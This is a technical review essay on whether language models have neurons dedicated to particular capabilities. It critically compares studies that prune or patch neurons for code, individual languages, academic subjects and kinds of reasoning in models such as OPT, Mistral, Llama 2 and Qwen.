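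The area also gives as much weight to wrecked models as to nearly intact ones. Compare two invented curves, with each point showing the remaining accuracy on code and then on text:

| Curve | Area | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| (100%, 100%) → (40%, 100%) → (0%, 0%) | 1.60 | 60% |
| (100%, 100%) → (80%, 80%) → (0%, 80%) → (0%, 0%) | 1.64 | 64% |

The first curve includes a model that has lost most of its accuracy on code and none on text. On the second curve, accuracy on code and text falls equally until a fifth of each is gone, yet this curve gets the higher percentage. For someone who wants to remove one skill and keep using the model, the first few points of the curve matter far more than the rest.

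### How much text accuracy it costs to remove code

Pochinkov and Schoots could cut accuracy on code by about 80% in OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model they tested, while reducing accuracy on general text by about 20%. If they accepted a loss of only 5% on text, they could cut accuracy on code by about 35%.

These losses are relative. The smaller OPT-1.3B, for example, initially predicts 70% of code tokens and 51% of general tokens correctly, so losses of 80% and 20% would reduce its accuracy to 14% and 41%. The model would be nearly useless for code but also noticeably worse at English, so the two capabilities are only partly separable.

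*Perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, makes the pruning look more selective than accuracy does. When the perplexity of OPT-6.7B on code had risen 64-fold, its perplexity on general text had only doubled. The two measures are compatible, because perplexity can keep rising steeply when accuracy is already near its minimum.

Removing general text and keeping code also worked. In the early experiments, the area was between 0.3 and 0.7 when general text was removed, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 when code was removed. This comes close to a double dissociation, which makes it harder to argue that code is merely the more fragile task. However, there seemed to be a limit to how well code could be kept, possibly because programs contain many comments and variable names that take some English to predict.

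Pochinkov and Schoots also used the method to stop Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, from writing toxic comments. Deleting 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons cut toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero and barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge exam, which fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. A second deletion of the same size reduced the exam score to 0%, worse than guessing, and raised the model's perplexity above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that the pruning had removed a few critical feed-forward neurons with very large activations. The ratio tends to spare neurons that every task needs, but it doesn't do so reliably, so a model that looks separable after one deletion can break after the next.

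### Feed-forward neurons against attention

The same procedure works on attention. After a head has mixed information from earlier positions, and before it adds the result to the residual stream, the mix is a list of numbers. Pochinkov and Schoots treated each number as a neuron and pruned these "attention neurons" in the same way. For each model they recorded the largest gap, at any point in the 50 rounds, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text:

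| Model | Gap when pruning feed-forward neurons | Gap when pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

In three of the four models, feed-forward neurons were clearly the better target. Whole attention heads were worse still. After 20 rounds, and on a more lenient measure of accuracy, pruning heads gave gaps of 15 to 19, compared with 39 to 66 for feed-forward neurons. This may be because feed-forward blocks hold the specialised knowledge, while attention does general work that both code and prose need, such as fetching an earlier word. But a head is also much larger than a neuron, so deleting one will remove more of what the other task needs, even if attention does contain specialised parts.

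The table also shows that measured separability depends on the type of neuron pruned. Pruning only attention neurons in OPT-1.3B makes code appear about half as separable as pruning only feed-forward neurons does.

Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, is the exception. Its two gaps are about equal, and it was less separable overall than the other three. It is also the only one of the four trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make models less separable, because a network that loses random neurons throughout training should learn to spread each skill across many neurons. Their result agrees with Filan and colleagues' finding that dropout made the wiring of image classifiers more clustered.

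Dropout may well make neurons more specialised, but comparing these four models can't establish this, because they also differ in their training data and the details of their neurons. RoBERTa also fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with dropout and once without.

### What next-token accuracy leaves out

All the results for code so far measure how often a model correctly predicts the next token of an existing file. Much of a program is easy to predict, and the most common tokens in the Python dataset include spaces, line breaks, brackets and words such as "import" and "self". A model could lose a lot of accuracy by forgetting punctuation conventions, so a large drop is weak evidence that it no longer understands algorithms.

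Pochinkov and Schoots checked whether the separation came from brackets and line breaks alone. They ignored the 50 most common tokens and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's ten best guesses. The separation became slightly larger, so other tokens contribute to it too. However, predicting the next token of an existing program is very different from writing a program that runs.

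Next-token accuracy can also overstate how well a pruned model retains a skill. In a next-token test, the model always continues from correct text. When it generates text, it continues from its own output, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that pruned models often do well on tasks that don't involve generating text but fail on tasks that do. A model that keeps 80% of its next-token accuracy on the Pile may therefore be unable to write a coherent page.

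*SCALPEL* (2026) describes a later method that removes capabilities by making small edits to a model's weights, and tests it on 24 language tasks in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The edits seemed to remove too much in some tasks, including ones that rely heavily on generation, such as dialogue. This matters for code generation and poetry critique because both require long outputs. The paper's explanation is that generation-heavy tasks use broad, shared machinery. That is plausible, but edits that are too strong would have the same effect.

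A model could also lose the ability to critique poetry completely without lowering its average on general text, because critiques of poems make up a tiny share of any general collection. The scoring makes this loss more likely. For example, a neuron that tracked line breaks and indentation, which matter in both Python and verse but seldom in ordinary prose, would be active on code and mostly inactive on the Pile, so selective pruning would delete it early as a code neuron. To find out whether poetry critique survives the removal of code, researchers would have to include critiques of poems in the retain dataset, or at least test the ability separately.

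Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from tests that require working programs. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, they studied versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for code or mathematics, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They scored the code models on HumanEval, 164 problems that each require a Python function that passes hidden tests. For each neuron, they calculated the difference between its average activation on the target task and on two other tasks, answering questions about a passage and everyday conversation. They then divided this difference by the spread of the neuron's activations.

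Deleting the 10% of neurons most selective for the target task reduced accuracy on it to zero, while performance on the other two tasks stayed fairly stable. Deleting the 10% at the opposite end of the ranking lowered the larger code model's HumanEval accuracy only from 85% to 79%. Across the pruning levels tested, deleting neurons from that end harmed the other two tasks more than deleting random neurons or the target's neurons did. This is the crossed pattern of a double dissociation, measured on real programs, and it makes the earlier results on code more believable.

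Still, the damage looks broader than a loss of programming, because the collapsed models produced incoherent text and got stuck in loops. Siam and colleagues also scored the other two tasks by how close in meaning the pruned model's answers were to the original model's, and a model can score reasonably well this way while getting details wrong. The developers had trained these models specifically for code or mathematics, so the models' neurons may be more specialised than those of a general model.

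Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether a little retraining would restore the lost skill, so it is unclear whether pruning erased it or only blocked access to it. Their models are also small and old by 2026 standards. Their results are best taken as early evidence that many feed-forward neurons matter more for code than for other text, and the exact percentages are much less important.

### Many kinds of text in Mistral 7B

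A single pair of tasks can't show whether neurons specialise in code or just in anything that looks unlike ordinary English. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) applies selective pruning to Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, and fills in a much larger damage matrix. It covers 19 kinds of text, including GitHub code, physics, biology, emails from the energy company Enron, patents, Wikipedia, philosophy papers (PhilPapers) and the proceedings of the European Parliament (EuroParl). For each kind, the experiment removes the neurons selected for it and measures how much of its original accuracy the model keeps on every kind. (The paper prints the importance ratio the other way up, which makes no difference as long as the lowest scores go first.)

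Overall, some groups of neurons are specific to a task, and the groups for related tasks overlap to varying degrees. But a few results are strange. The model kept 78% of its accuracy on EuroParl, a dataset of parliamentary proceedings, when it lost the neurons selected for that dataset. It kept only 44%, the lowest for any group removed, when it lost the neurons selected for PhilPapers, a dataset of philosophy papers.

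This fails the within-task comparison that Davies recommends. Parliamentary debate seems unlikely to depend on philosophy. More likely, both collections include text in languages other than English, and the PhilPapers selection happened to catch neurons that handle those languages. If so, "PhilPapers neurons" is a misleading name. The method finds neurons that are unusually active on a collection of documents, and a collection can differ from other text in ways unrelated to its subject.

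The study also tested the model on exam questions in different subjects, and after one removal its accuracy on abstract algebra rose to 118% of the original level. Chance is a likelier explanation than the deleted neurons having interfered with the task. If a hypothetical model gets 33 of 100 questions right before a removal and 39 after it, it has reached 118% with six extra correct answers, which could easily be lucky guesses. *Fairness Pruning* (2026), which deletes between 5 and 40 neurons from a small Llama model, treats its own scores above 100% as noise for this reason. Every entry in a damage matrix needs a margin of error, because a fall of a few percent is as suspect as a rise.

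### The untrained network

In its Mistral study, *Modularity in Transformers* repeats the selection of neurons in an untrained version of the model with random weights, a control that most research on specialised neurons lacks. If the overlaps between tasks came only from training, they should vanish in this version, but they partly persisted. The paper takes this as a sign that the network has some structure from the start, which training then refines.

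The overlap could instead come from the texts. Even in an untrained network, the same token always enters as the same vector. If a neuron's random incoming weights line up with the vector for an opening brace, the neuron will be active throughout programs in C and JavaScript and mostly inactive in novels, so the formula will give it a high score for code. It will also appear on the lists for both programming languages, making them overlap even though the network can't write either language. Two collections that share a lot of vocabulary will tend to share neurons whether or not the network has been trained.

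Experiments with other methods support this explanation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into patterns that people can interpret. On Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the patterns from randomised models often got interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. The scores fell close to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise, so that a word no longer had the same vector each time it appeared. A consistent link between words and vectors was therefore enough to produce much of what had looked like learned structure. However, the randomised models' patterns tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, even in late layers, whereas those in trained models became more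 abstract.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, ran a similar check that included Mistral 7B. They looked for groups of residual-stream dimensions that respond to a concept, such as animals or professions, and found no coherent groups in untrained models. A weak signal remained, most strongly in Mistral, which they attribute to similarities between input vectors that persist after passing through random weights. They suggest that Mistral's small vocabulary strengthens the effect.

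One earlier control gave the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues took their lists of the most predictive neurons for each narrow ability in T5 and Switch Transformer, and measured what share of one list also appeared on another. Each list held 1% of a layer's neurons, so two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.01. In the untrained models the average overlap was indeed about 0.01, even between abilities of the same type. In the trained models it was much higher, especially within a type. (Lists for factual knowledge and for language tasks also overlapped more than chance, so some neurons were good at both.)

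The two controls differ in several ways, including the models, but the most important difference is probably the text being compared. Zhang and colleagues tested how well neurons distinguish two answers to the same kind of question. In the word-sense tests, both sets of sentences contain the same ambiguous word. In the knowledge tests, each false statement is a true one with one name swapped for another. Vocabulary therefore helps an untrained neuron much less in these tests than in the Mistral study, which compared whole collections of documents with very different vocabularies.

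The untrained control shows that raw overlap between two lists of neurons does not measure how much two capabilities share. If code and patents overlap by 0.30 in the trained model and 0.25 in the untrained one (invented figures), training accounts for at most a small part of the overlap. The control weakens conclusions from the damage matrix much less, because an untrained network has no accuracy to lose, and any damage to a trained model is damage to something it learned.

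Selective pruning may still have picked neurons because they respond to the vocabulary of code. Deleting the neurons that respond to braces would harm a trained model's predictions on code but not on novels, which would make programming look like a separate ability. Comparing code with prose can't rule this out, however much more the pruning harms code. Finding neurons that respond to more than the look of the text would require two datasets with nearly the same tokens, such as working programs and the same programs with a bug in each.

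## Neuron tests across languages, subjects and kinds of reasoning

Two studies from August 2026 seem to disagree about which abilities have their own neurons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found neurons for code and for particular human languages, but none for academic subjects such as biology or history. Han and colleagues found mostly separate neurons for grammar, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, even though most of their tasks were in English. These findings have different implications for poetry critique, which uses much the same words as other English prose. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, a model probably has code neurons but no poetry-critique neurons. Critique could have its own neurons if Han and colleagues are right and it takes a distinct kind of reasoning.

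The two teams picked their neurons in different ways, and research on human languages shows how much that choice can matter.

### Neurons for a single language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for feed-forward neurons that are active in one or two languages and quiet in the rest. They gave Llama 2 and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of six or seven languages, and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. They then rescaled each neuron's frequencies to add up to 1 and computed the entropy:

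LAPE = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the rescaled frequency for language k, and LAPE stands for "language activation probability entropy". A low LAPE means that the neuron is active mostly in a few languages. For example, if a neuron is active on 40% of Chinese tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of French tokens, its rescaled frequencies are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and its LAPE is 0.64. A neuron equally active in all three languages has a LAPE of 1.10.

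Tang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, excluding those rarely active in any language, and set their activations to zero. Removing one language's neurons mainly raised perplexity on that language. They also had GPT-4 grade answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a ten-point scale. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the average grade for answers in Chinese from 4.3 to 2.5, while removing another language's neurons lowered it only to between 3.2 and 3.9. The Chinese and Japanese sets shared about a quarter of their neurons, probably because the two scripts have characters in common.

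One damaged answer suggests what these neurons do. When asked in Simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Everest, the model stayed on topic but wrote in Traditional characters mixed with English. It had lost control of its output language but kept at least some of its ability to answer.

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) removed LAPE neurons from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Removing the neurons hardly changed any score. A neuron can therefore be active for a language without being necessary for answering questions in it.

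Le and Li's own method, CRANE, starts from the model's output and works backwards, dividing the credit for that output among the neurons in each layer. It selects neurons whose credit comes in occasional large bursts for one language but not for the others. The table shows accuracy in percent after removing different sets:

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
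| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Random, same number as CRANE's Vietnamese set | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The model depends on CRANE's Vietnamese neurons for Vietnamese, since removing them lowered its accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. But it depends on them for English too. English accuracy fell by 10.6 points without the Vietnamese neurons and by 11.0 points without the English ones, so the English set barely passes Davies's within-task comparison. The Chinese set fails it, because removing either of the other sets lowered Chinese accuracy more. Chinese accuracy also had little room to fall, as the intact model scores only about 10 points above guessing. Le and Li reasonably call these neurons selective but not exclusive.

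They summarise each removal with a score called LangSpec-F1, which combines two quantities:

precision = (drop in target language) / (drop in target language + largest drop in another language)

recall = (drop in target language) / (original score in target language)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. For the Vietnamese set, precision is 0.58, recall is 0.40 and the score is 0.47. The score means little without a random control. When Le and Li graded written answers instead of exam questions, the English set scored 0.53, but an equal number of random neurons scored 0.44.

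The two teams' results for LAPE may be compatible. Neurons that help a model produce Vietnamese words may matter a great deal for writing Vietnamese but very little for choosing between options A and B. However, Le and Li also found little effect on written answers, possibly in part because they used a smaller model.

### Languages and code against academic subjects

Armstrong and colleagues also started from activations, but they used the same procedure to compare two sets of domains. The first set was English, Spanish, Chinese and code. The second was four groups of exam questions, covering quantitative subjects, biomedical subjects, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They used three models from different families, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total.

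For each neuron they measured the average size of its activation, M, in each domain. The neuron's *domain share* is the fraction of this activity that belongs to one domain:

share(d) = M(d) / (sum of M over all four domains)

A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 25% in each. Armstrong and colleagues called a neuron strongly selective if its largest share exceeded 60%, which means it is more than 4.5 times as active in that domain as its average in the other three. For example, a hypothetical neuron with an average activation of 0.9 on code and 0.2 on each of the other domains would fall just short, because its share for code is 0.9/1.5, or exactly 60%.

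They excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activation. These neurons are very active in every domain, and removing them harms performance in every domain, which would obscure any selective effect. Excluding them is sensible when looking for specialised neurons, but it leaves part of any shared core out of the experiment.

Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed the 60% threshold for languages and code, but none of the 939,008 neurons passed it for academic subjects. For 99% of neurons, the largest subject share was at most 38.8%. A neuron with that share is about 1.9 times as active on one subject group as on the average of the others. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time, so the activations contained information about the subject even though no neurons were dedicated to it.

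Armstrong and colleagues then tested whether the models needed the neurons. They switched off the 2% with the highest share for a domain, whether or not those neurons passed the threshold, and subtracted the damage done by an equal number of random neurons:

net damage = (loss without the domain's neurons) − (loss without random neurons)

For languages and code, they measured loss in *nats*. If the loss rises by 1 nat, the model's probability for the correct next token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7.

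| Model | Neurons above 60% | Net damage to own domain | Net damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.01 |

In Mistral-7B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats and the loss on English by 0.013, which is about as close to the matrix for distinct parameters as real results get. Removing just 0.5% of the neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats. The paper's most striking figure, a ratio of 595 to 1, is less meaningful because its denominator is very close to zero.

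The low overlap between the sets is also weaker evidence than it looks. No two language or code sets had a Jaccard index above 0.003, whereas two random sets of 2% of neurons would have one of about 0.01. But a neuron's shares must add up to 100%, so a high share for Chinese rules out a high share for Spanish. The ranking therefore lowers the overlap whatever the model is like. The sets for academic subjects were nearly as separate, with overlaps of at most 0.016, even though these subjects supposedly have no neurons of their own.

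Armstrong and colleagues suggest that models develop separate neurons where the training data divides into different sets of tokens. Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, while questions about physics and biology share most of theirs. This explanation fits their results, but they proposed it after seeing those results, which covered only eight domains. It also doesn't establish what the neurons do. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers, where a model selects its next word, so many of them may help it write a language rather than understand it.

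### Are the subject matrices flat?

Armstrong and colleagues' figures suggest that removing an academic subject's neurons damages that subject more than others, although they describe the damage matrices as "flat". Depending on the model, removal lowered accuracy on the subject itself by an average of 0.121 to 0.181, net of the random control, and on other subjects by an average of 0.031 to 0.076. If these figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, as seems likely, the losses are roughly 12 to 18 percentage points against 3 to 8.

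The reported ratio between the two averages was no higher than 2.4 in any model. A ratio of 2.4 is far below those for languages, but it still means that removing a subject's neurons causes more than twice as much loss on that subject as on others. However, the published ranges imply that at least one model had a higher ratio. The model with the lowest average loss on other subjects, 0.031, had an average loss of at least 0.121 on the target subject, which gives a ratio of at least 3.9.

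The appendix describes own-subject and other-subject losses as similar for three of the four groups, and reports losses in every subject for the elementary-science neurons, which would put the overall ratio close to 1. Elementary science was also the only group whose questions came from different benchmarks, so its neurons may partly reflect the style of the questions. The reported figures can't all be right, but they fit "weakly and unevenly selective" better than "flat".

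### Code neurons that carry mathematics

The experiment also shows that code neurons aren't only for code. Armstrong and colleagues tested the damaged models on 150 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems written in English. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
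| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. In two of the three models, removing the English neurons made little difference. With 150 problems, differences of about five points can easily arise by chance, but the effect of the code neurons is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

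Qwen's loss is 17.3 points relative to the random control but only 12.0 relative to the intact model, because random removal happened to raise the model's accuracy. That increase makes the loss look larger, although Armstrong and colleagues cite it as a reason to call the result conservative. They also used only one random set, so it is unknown how much the control would vary.

Code and school mathematics may share neurons because both involve tracking quantities through a series of steps. The neurons may instead merely respond to digits, equals signs and brackets, which appear in both code and written solutions. Either way, when Pochinkov and Schoots removed coding ability from models, they may also have removed much of the models' ability to do arithmetic. Their test on general text would barely detect that loss.

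### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

Han and colleagues used a method that largely avoids the problem of vocabulary. Each of their tasks consists of *minimal pairs*, two problems that are nearly identical but have different answers. One pair consists of short Python functions that differ in a single operator:

- y = x\*4; z = y+3, which returns 19 when x is 4
- y = x\*4; z = y\*3, which returns 48 when x is 4

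A neuron that responds to the general look of Python will be about equally active on both inputs, so only neurons that respond to the difference between them can explain why the model gives different answers.

The most direct way to find those neurons would be to run the model on the first problem, replace one neuron's activation with its value from the second, and see how far the answer shifts. The models in this study have between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, so doing this for each of them would take millions of runs per problem. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once:

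1. Run the model on both problems and record every neuron's activation just before the answer.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers the first problem's answer to the second's.
3. Compute the gradient of this preference for each neuron, which indicates how much the preference would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. One backward pass through the network gives all the gradients.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its two activations.
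5. Add up the scores over all the pairs in the task, and keep the neurons with the highest positive totals.

In symbols, the score for one pair is

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × gradient

Three invented neurons show what this picks out:

| Neuron | Original | Alternative | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the operator and affects the answer | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Detects the operator but doesn't affect the answer | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
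| Affects the answer but is equally active on both | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The model may depend heavily on the last neuron, but the method can't detect that dependence. The scores are also approximate, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and the real change may be large. Han and colleagues therefore checked the results by replacing the activations.

Their 46 tasks covered language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). The language tasks mostly tested grammar, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands". In a typical physical pair, the model has to say whether light is absorbed or reflected, first by a piece of charcoal and then by a shiny knife. In a typical social pair, it has to say how Ali feels after winning a competition and how he feels after losing one. They kept only pairs on which the model got both answers right, and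 only tasks where it did so on at least 60% of pairs.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Han and colleagues' sets of 0.1% of neurons had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. These are raw values. (They normalised the overlaps in one of their diagrams, but not in the analysis.)

It helps to compare these values with chance. If two random sets each contain a fraction p of the neurons, they should have a fraction p² in common, and together they should cover 2p − p². The expected Jaccard index is

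p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

With p = 0.001, two random sets would overlap by about 0.05%. Tasks in different domains therefore overlap about 60 times as much as random sets, and tasks in the same domain about 260 times as much.

In a model with 2 million neurons, each set would contain 2,000, and two random sets would share about two. An overlap of 3.0% means that two sets share about 117 neurons, or 6% of each set, and an overlap of 12.9% means that they share about 457, or 23%. Tasks therefore rely on mostly different neurons, even when they are in the same domain.

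The comparison with random sets exaggerates the sharing somewhat, because the important neurons tend to be in the same middle-to-late layers. If they all came from a quarter of the model, chance overlap would be about 0.2%. That is still far below 3.0%, so some neurons matter in more than one domain. A few of these may only handle features the prompts share, such as a choice between two options.

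### What happened when the neurons changed

Han and colleagues' average losses of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains conceal large differences between the four domains:

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on same domain | Loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
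| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has 20 tasks, which gives it about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, so it dominates the average of 25.9. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1. Nine of the formal tasks are variations on arithmetic, such as adding two or three numbers in digits or in words, so we would expect them to share neurons. Social reasoning is the weakest case, and its difference in losses was not statistically significant.

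In the language row, removing language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by only half a point, but this doesn't show that the models can reason without language. They still had to read the questions, nearly all of which contained English. The paired sentences in the language test differ in details such as singular and plural, so the method found neurons for those details. The neurons needed to understand a sentence at all are probably active on both versions, so the score misses them.

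The size of the losses also depends on what replaces the activations. Han and colleagues used the values from the alternative problem, which feed the model evidence for the wrong answer. They repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with zeros instead:

| Domain | Same-domain loss with alternative values | Same-domain loss with zeros | Other-domain loss with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
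| Language | 19.6 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The pattern holds when the neurons are set to zero, but the losses are much smaller. Feeding false information through the formal-reasoning neurons lowers performance by 33 points, while setting them to zero lowers it by 6. The model evidently uses these neurons but can perform fairly well without them. The results from setting neurons to zero are more relevant to someone who wants to remove a capability.

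Separation also weakens as the sets grow. The overlaps below are averages over all six models, and the accuracy losses come from Qwen2.5-32B, with equal weight for each domain and alternative values as replacements:

| Neurons per task | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Chance overlap | Loss on same domain | Loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
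| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With the top 0.05% of neurons, the same-domain loss is 13 times the loss on other domains, but with the top 5% it is only 2.6 times as large. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but that explains only a small part of the drop. The highest-ranked neurons are the most specialised, and those further down matter increasingly for other domains too.

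Han and colleagues also give one example of a longer answer, in which they asked Qwen2.5-32B how leaving a rubber band in a hot car would affect it, after setting the top 5% of neurons for one domain at a time to zero. Without the language neurons, the model got the physics right but made errors such as "entangment". It wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when the physical-reasoning neurons were zeroed instead. A test of code generation and poetry critique would need this kind of evidence, though the result of a single example could easily be due to chance.

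### Could the prompts explain the groups?

Tasks in the same domain have similar wording, which might cause the neuron sets to overlap. Han and colleagues checked this in two ways.

They first repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both answers right on 77% of the grammar pairs, but on fewer than 10% of the pairs in each reasoning domain. Its overlaps showed a weak grouping by domain, which mostly disappeared when they left out the language tasks. This suggests that similar prompts alone do not produce the four groups in every model. But GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models, and it usually gave the same answer to both problems in a reasoning pair, which left little for attribution patching to explain. A large model that could read the problems but not solve them would be a better control.

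The other check measured the similarity of the prompts directly. Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups using neuron overlap, then using several measures of similarity in wording or meaning. They compared each grouping with the four domains on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Agreement with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
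| Sentence meaning (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Word meaning (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen's own input vectors | 0.04 |

Neuron overlap did much better than the alternatives. In a regression, two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This same-domain effect was smallest when the researchers controlled for sentence meaning, with a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other similarity measures. Meaning may account for a fair amount of the grouping, but not all of it.

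Format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question, so some of the neurons these tasks share may help the model copy the pattern of the examples. Swapping the templates of the physical and social problems would show how much format matters.

### Localisers from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a *localiser*, which compares activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They recorded the output of every layer for 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the 1% of units with the largest difference between the two. Each unit is one dimension of the residual stream, so it carries contributions from many neurons.

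Setting these units to zero severely impaired the models' language. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models all continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", but Mistral-7B with the units zeroed produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Zeroing random units did little harm. The selected units also responded less to arithmetic and C++ code than to English sentences.

Hanna and colleagues doubt that this reveals a language network. A few units in a language model have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a method based on differences in activation is likely to pick them. Even storing these units with slightly reduced precision can ruin a model, so setting them to zero would damage almost any ability. To show that the units are specific to language, researchers would need to find a task that the model can still do without them.

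The localiser worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard problems with easy ones. They looked for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, which require similar logic but no thinking about minds. Removing the selected units had a specific effect on reasoning in only three of ten models and on social tasks in only four.

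Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the test on 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, including five that also process images (*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, 2025). Removing the selected units did no more harm overall than removing random ones. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the units with the lowest activation did the most harm. Removing units selected by the mathematics localiser harmed social reasoning more than removing those selected by the social localiser.

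Some localiser results are more encouraging. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues compared 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found units that support several kinds of agreement (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*). *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports groups of units selective for language, mathematics and social reasoning in a model whose training encouraged similar units to lie close together. The difference in response was 1.39 standard units for language, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.15 for social reasoning. As in the results of Han and colleagues, the evidence for dedicated units is weakest for social reasoning.

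### Circuits for grammar and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues also used minimal pairs and a gradient method, but found much weaker separation than Han and colleagues. Their circuits had to recover at least 85% of the model's performance without help from the rest of the network. Han and colleagues took the top-ranked neurons, whether or not those neurons could do the task on their own.

This difference may explain much of the disagreement. A circuit has to cover the whole path from input to answer, so it contains general-purpose components that a short list of top neurons can leave out. Every feed-forward block appeared in every circuit, and most of the connections common to all tasks linked one such block to another. Excluding this shared part cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap between tasks fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the circuits had other parts in common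 too.

The median overlap between grammar circuits was about 1.4 times the overlap between grammar and reasoning circuits. Han and colleagues' larger sets, with 5% of neurons per task, also overlapped 1.4 times as much within domains as across them. The match is a coincidence, since the units are different. But in both cases, separation looks weaker when the selection includes more of what the model uses.

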